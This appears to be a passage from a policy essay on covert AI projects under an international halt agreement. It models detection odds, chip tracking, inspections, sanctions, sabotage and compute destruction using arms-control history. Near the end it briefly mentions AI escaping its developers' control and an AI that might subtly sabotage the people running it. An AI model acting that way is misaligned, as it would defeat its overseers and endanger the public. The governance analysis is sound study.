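| 20% | 64% | 33% | 7% |
| 40% | 36% | 8% | 0.2% |

With a 20% chance of detection each year, an advantage of 1,000 and a penalty of 50 if caught, the two-year project has an expected reward of 622 and the 12-year project only 22. Rivals could reduce the slow project's expected reward to zero by threatening a penalty of about 74, but they would have to threaten nearly 1,800 to do the same for the fast one.

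The calculation assumes the same chance of discovery every year, which probably overstates the cheater's risk of being caught over many years. A project that escaped notice in its first year may be well hidden. Suppose half of all projects have a 2% yearly chance of discovery and the other half 38%, so that the average in the first year is still 20%. The chance of lasting two years rises only slightly, to 67%. But the chance of lasting 12 years rises from 7% to 39%, because almost all the survivors are well-hidden projects. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued for 17 years under the treaty banning it, may have been a project of this kind.

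Rivals also need time to act. If they take a year to respond, finding out in the project's final year is too late to stop it. The two-year project then succeeds 80% of the time instead of 64%, while the 12-year project's chances rise only from 7% to 9%. Governments that respond slowly are therefore at much greater risk from a short project than from a long one.

### How the parties would check

The proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus mostly on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker of RAND, Kulp and colleagues, divides the task in two. The parties first check what happens on the computers that a country declares, and then check that it has no others. A covert project is mainly a problem for the second check.

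*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips from sales records, compulsory reports and power use, and track each new chip from the factory. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

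A hidden stock of chips could far exceed the ban's limit. At the rate per chip that Berg and Ho assumed, a project with 500,000 H100e would pass 10^24 operations in under an hour. Monitors would be very unlikely to notice one such run at an unknown site, so they would have to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a secret building may be hard to spot.

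Four kinds of check would support one another:

| Check | What it could reveal | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips that left a factory and never reached a declared site | Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | Missing chips, or work that differs from what the operator declared | Engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices |
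| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | A project's existence and purpose | The result depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Sites, purchases and people that nobody declared | Other governments may not believe the evidence |

Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the case for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, say about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, which is far less than the data centres cost. But a covert project would be in the remaining 1%, where this hardware would not help.

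People may be the best source on that remainder. If 200 people know what a project is for, and each has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18%. With 1,000 people it is 63%. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also lists leaks as an obstacle to secrecy, one that grows with the number of people who know. A government can choose loyal staff and tell most of them nothing, as the Soviet Union did, so each person's chance of revealing the project could be much lower. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and fill the world with false information, and concludes that human sources will matter more.

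The designers of these checks disagree about when they would work. Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers, three technical and three based on people, could verify compliance on its own if fully built. But they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done, and they say it is unclear how well the human layers would work. Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tested the whole system.

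In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming, for example, that algorithms would improve rapidly and that rules would have to cover small data centres and secret military work. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, gives one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the work but is not neutral.

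Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, although they warn that better AI could weaken it. The groups disagree partly because they expect governments to accept different amounts of intrusion. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras tomorrow if the host country let them in.

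The odds of discovering a secret project depend on how soon the checks are in place. Suppose the yearly chance of discovery were 5% for the first five years of an agreement and 20% after that. A five-year project started on the first day would stay hidden 77% of the time, compared with 33% if the yearly chance were 20% from the start. For a 12-year project started that day, the figures would be 16% and 7%. Building the checks before signing would mainly protect against short projects.

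### Why governments may refuse the inspections

States have been least willing to grant physical access. A state could ease the fear of cheating that prevents agreements by opening its territory to inspectors, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who can confirm the absence of banned weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without making the inspected state easier to defeat, and often no level of inspection does both.

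After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it no longer had much to hide, because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would accept no general limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, because spies could count those without inspections.

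Coe and Vaynman also set out when a state would keep its side of a deal. In their model, a state can secretly try to arm in each period, at some cost and with some chance of success. The deal survives if

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying.

An attempt is exposed when monitors notice it, or when it succeeds and the new weapon becomes obvious. The table applies this condition, without its discount for future losses, to an invented example in which the deal is worth 100 and a secret effort costs 5 a year.

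| Gain from success | Chance of success each year | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 13% |

A larger reward for cheating can make a deal depend on almost perfect monitoring, which is the case writers such as Aschenbrenner have in mind. But if hidden projects are slow, a deal can work with modest monitoring even when the reward is enormous. An agreement that slows hidden projects by limiting their access to chips could therefore rely on less intrusive inspections.

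AI is hard to inspect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares missile silos, which are large and serve one purpose, with a fermenter that may hold beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large cluster of AI chips is as visible as a silo, but it may be running permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work at the same time. Inspectors could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its best laboratory works. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states hesitate to limit it for fear of losing the civilian benefits.

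Daley thinks these difficulties reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves the other side uncertain. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither figure came from a purely technical calculation. The treaty of that year left out underground tests.

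Better technology might help if it could confirm that a country was complying without revealing anything else. Daley wants governments to test whether monitoring devices can do this, and to let the inspected country check exactly what the devices reported. He admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. Scientists spent two decades preparing the checks for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, and he thinks AI does not allow that much time.

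Even a check that detects cheating can come too late. Daley writes that detecting a banned training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". An army can destroy an illegal missile when it finds one, but a government may have copies of a trained model anywhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick way to demand an explanation.

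### What the other side could do

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that disarmament experts worried about detecting violations and neglected what would follow. He argued that a cheater will not fear discovery if it expects to discourage, avoid or absorb the response. His 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had considered four responses: world opinion, political action by the injured country, military measures to restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further.

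Iklé thought restoring the balance was a weak deterrent. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his summary of the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, the cost C is zero if the response only restores the balance, so cheating has a positive expected reward however small the chance of staying hidden. Iklé believed that to deter cheating, the injured country had to be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to accept a more dangerous arms race than the one the agreement had ended.

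For AI, restoring the balance would mean resuming development on the monitored chips. This could work quickly if the cheater had few chips. A hidden project with computing power equal to 500,000 H100 chips might move at one fourteenth of the speed of unrestricted research, if doubling the number of researchers raises the pace only about 1.4 times. In five years it would do what the rest of the world could do in about four months, and in 12 years what the rest could do in about ten months. A rival that started with the same software and resumed at full speed could therefore repeat the cheater's work in months. The rival would be safe if the cheater needed longer than that to turn its lead into power, as it probably would if it had to build factories or new weapons.

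The estimate favors the honest side because it leaves out the help the cheater could get from published research and from any monitored chips its government seized. If AI had already begun to speed up its own development, four months might be too long.

A government can catch up with a cheater more easily if it keeps more of its own capability. According to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the Nixon administration tried in 1969 and 1970 to find the lowest level of forces above which nobody could hide a strategically significant violation. The idea was to keep enough weapons that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm them. An AI agreement that let permitted AI systems keep improving would apply the same idea.

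Sanctions would punish a violator, but they work slowly, and Iklé doubted that governments would sustain them. He thought they would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that an injured country might have more important business with the violator. Britain and the United States behaved much as he described when they found the Soviet biological programme. Roberts, writing 40 years later, was somewhat more hopeful. He noted that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's position in the 1990s, but North Korea later built its bombs.

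Roberts saw two more problems that would probably recur with AI. Countries that feel no threat from a violation rarely help to punish it, so Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea. Governments also have to believe the evidence. The Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia failed to convince many American allies. It would probably be harder to persuade them that an ordinary-looking building contained a dangerous training run, especially if the evidence came from secret sources. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of penalties, such as extra inspections and then the loss of access to each other's markets.

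MIRI's draft lists disrupting the violator's project last among its penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on sabotage from the start, ranging from quiet interference with a training run to attacks on data centres. Sabotage could stop a project in days, before sanctions had any effect. But it works only if the other side knows where the project is, and it may not work after the violator has copied the finished model. If the violator has nuclear weapons, an attack on its soil could also start the war the agreement was meant to make less likely.

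A threat of sabotage also needs a clear trigger. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that both nuclear powers know this. With AI, the trigger would be a judgment by a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", that a project had become too dangerous. A leader might strike because of a mistaken report, or hesitate until the project had finished.

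### What happens to the idle chips

Resuming development requires a large stock of working chips. Tom Davidson worries that this stock would be "dry tinder" if the agreement collapsed. Discovering a covert project could itself set off an unrestricted race.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government could disable or destroy the other's monitored chips if the deal collapsed. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, explains that this is meant to stop either side from seizing a decisive advantage in compute.

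The critic replied that the same switch would let each government cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. A country that depended less on AI chips might profit from destroying everyone's chips. The plan also lacks an agreed way to settle disputes before either side uses the switch. One of its authors answered that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be much better than what exists now.

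Destroying the chips would also remove the quickest way to catch up. If 5 million H100e survived worldwide and governments used them all for research, they would have only ten times the compute of a hidden project with 500,000, instead of 200 times. On the same assumption about research speed, the hidden project would move at about a third of its rivals' pace instead of a fourteenth. Governments therefore have a reason to keep their chips if they expect undetected projects, and to destroy them if they mainly fear a sudden race.

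A collapse is quite likely on the designers' own figures. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites their estimate of roughly a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If all of that were collapse, spread evenly, the yearly chance would be about 6%. Combined with a 20% yearly chance of discovery, a 12-year project has the following prospects:

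- Rivals discover it first: 77%.
- The agreement collapses while the project is still hidden: 20%.
- The project finishes in secret while the agreement lasts: 3%.

A collapse of the agreement is more than six times as likely as a secret success, so a government might start a hidden project mainly to be ahead when the agreement ends. It would need only better algorithms to run on the chips it recovered, not a decisive lead in secret. Destroying the monitored chips would remove much of this reward, which is the best argument for the switch.

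### Whether the cheater would fear its own AI

A cheater might also lose control of the system it built. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, and that failing to do so could lead to human extinction. A government that shared that view would have some reason to comply with an agreement even without outside enforcement.

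Even a small fear of losing control can deter a slow project. Suppose again that losing control counts as a loss of 5,000 against an advantage of 1,000, that being caught counts as a loss of 50, and that rivals have a 20% chance each year of catching the project. The two-year project stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing control exceeds about 16%. For the 12-year project the threshold is only about 5%, because its expected reward is small even without that risk.

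Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. On these invented payoffs, a government that accepted that figure for its own work would give up the slow project and go ahead with the fast one. But the experts were not asked about a covert project, which would have fewer specialists to check its work and no outsiders to criticise it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the people running such a project would not want to rely on an AI that might be subtly sabotaging them.

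How much the fear of losing control deters a state from cheating depends on why it signed. A state that signed out of this fear has little reason to secretly build the AI it fears, unless it suspects that its rival is already doing so. A state that signed to hold back a stronger rival may not feel the fear at all. Scher and colleagues welcome supporters who do not share their concern about control, since a halt would also reduce other dangers such as war and mass unemployment. Those supporters would make an agreement easier to reach, but inspectors would have to watch them more closely.

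A cheater that took the danger seriously could spend longer on safety, but this would give rivals more time to discover the project. If two extra years of testing turned a two-year project into a four-year one, its chance of staying hidden would fall from 64% to 41%. This gives cheaters a reason to skip the testing, so stricter monitoring could make the remaining hidden projects more dangerous.
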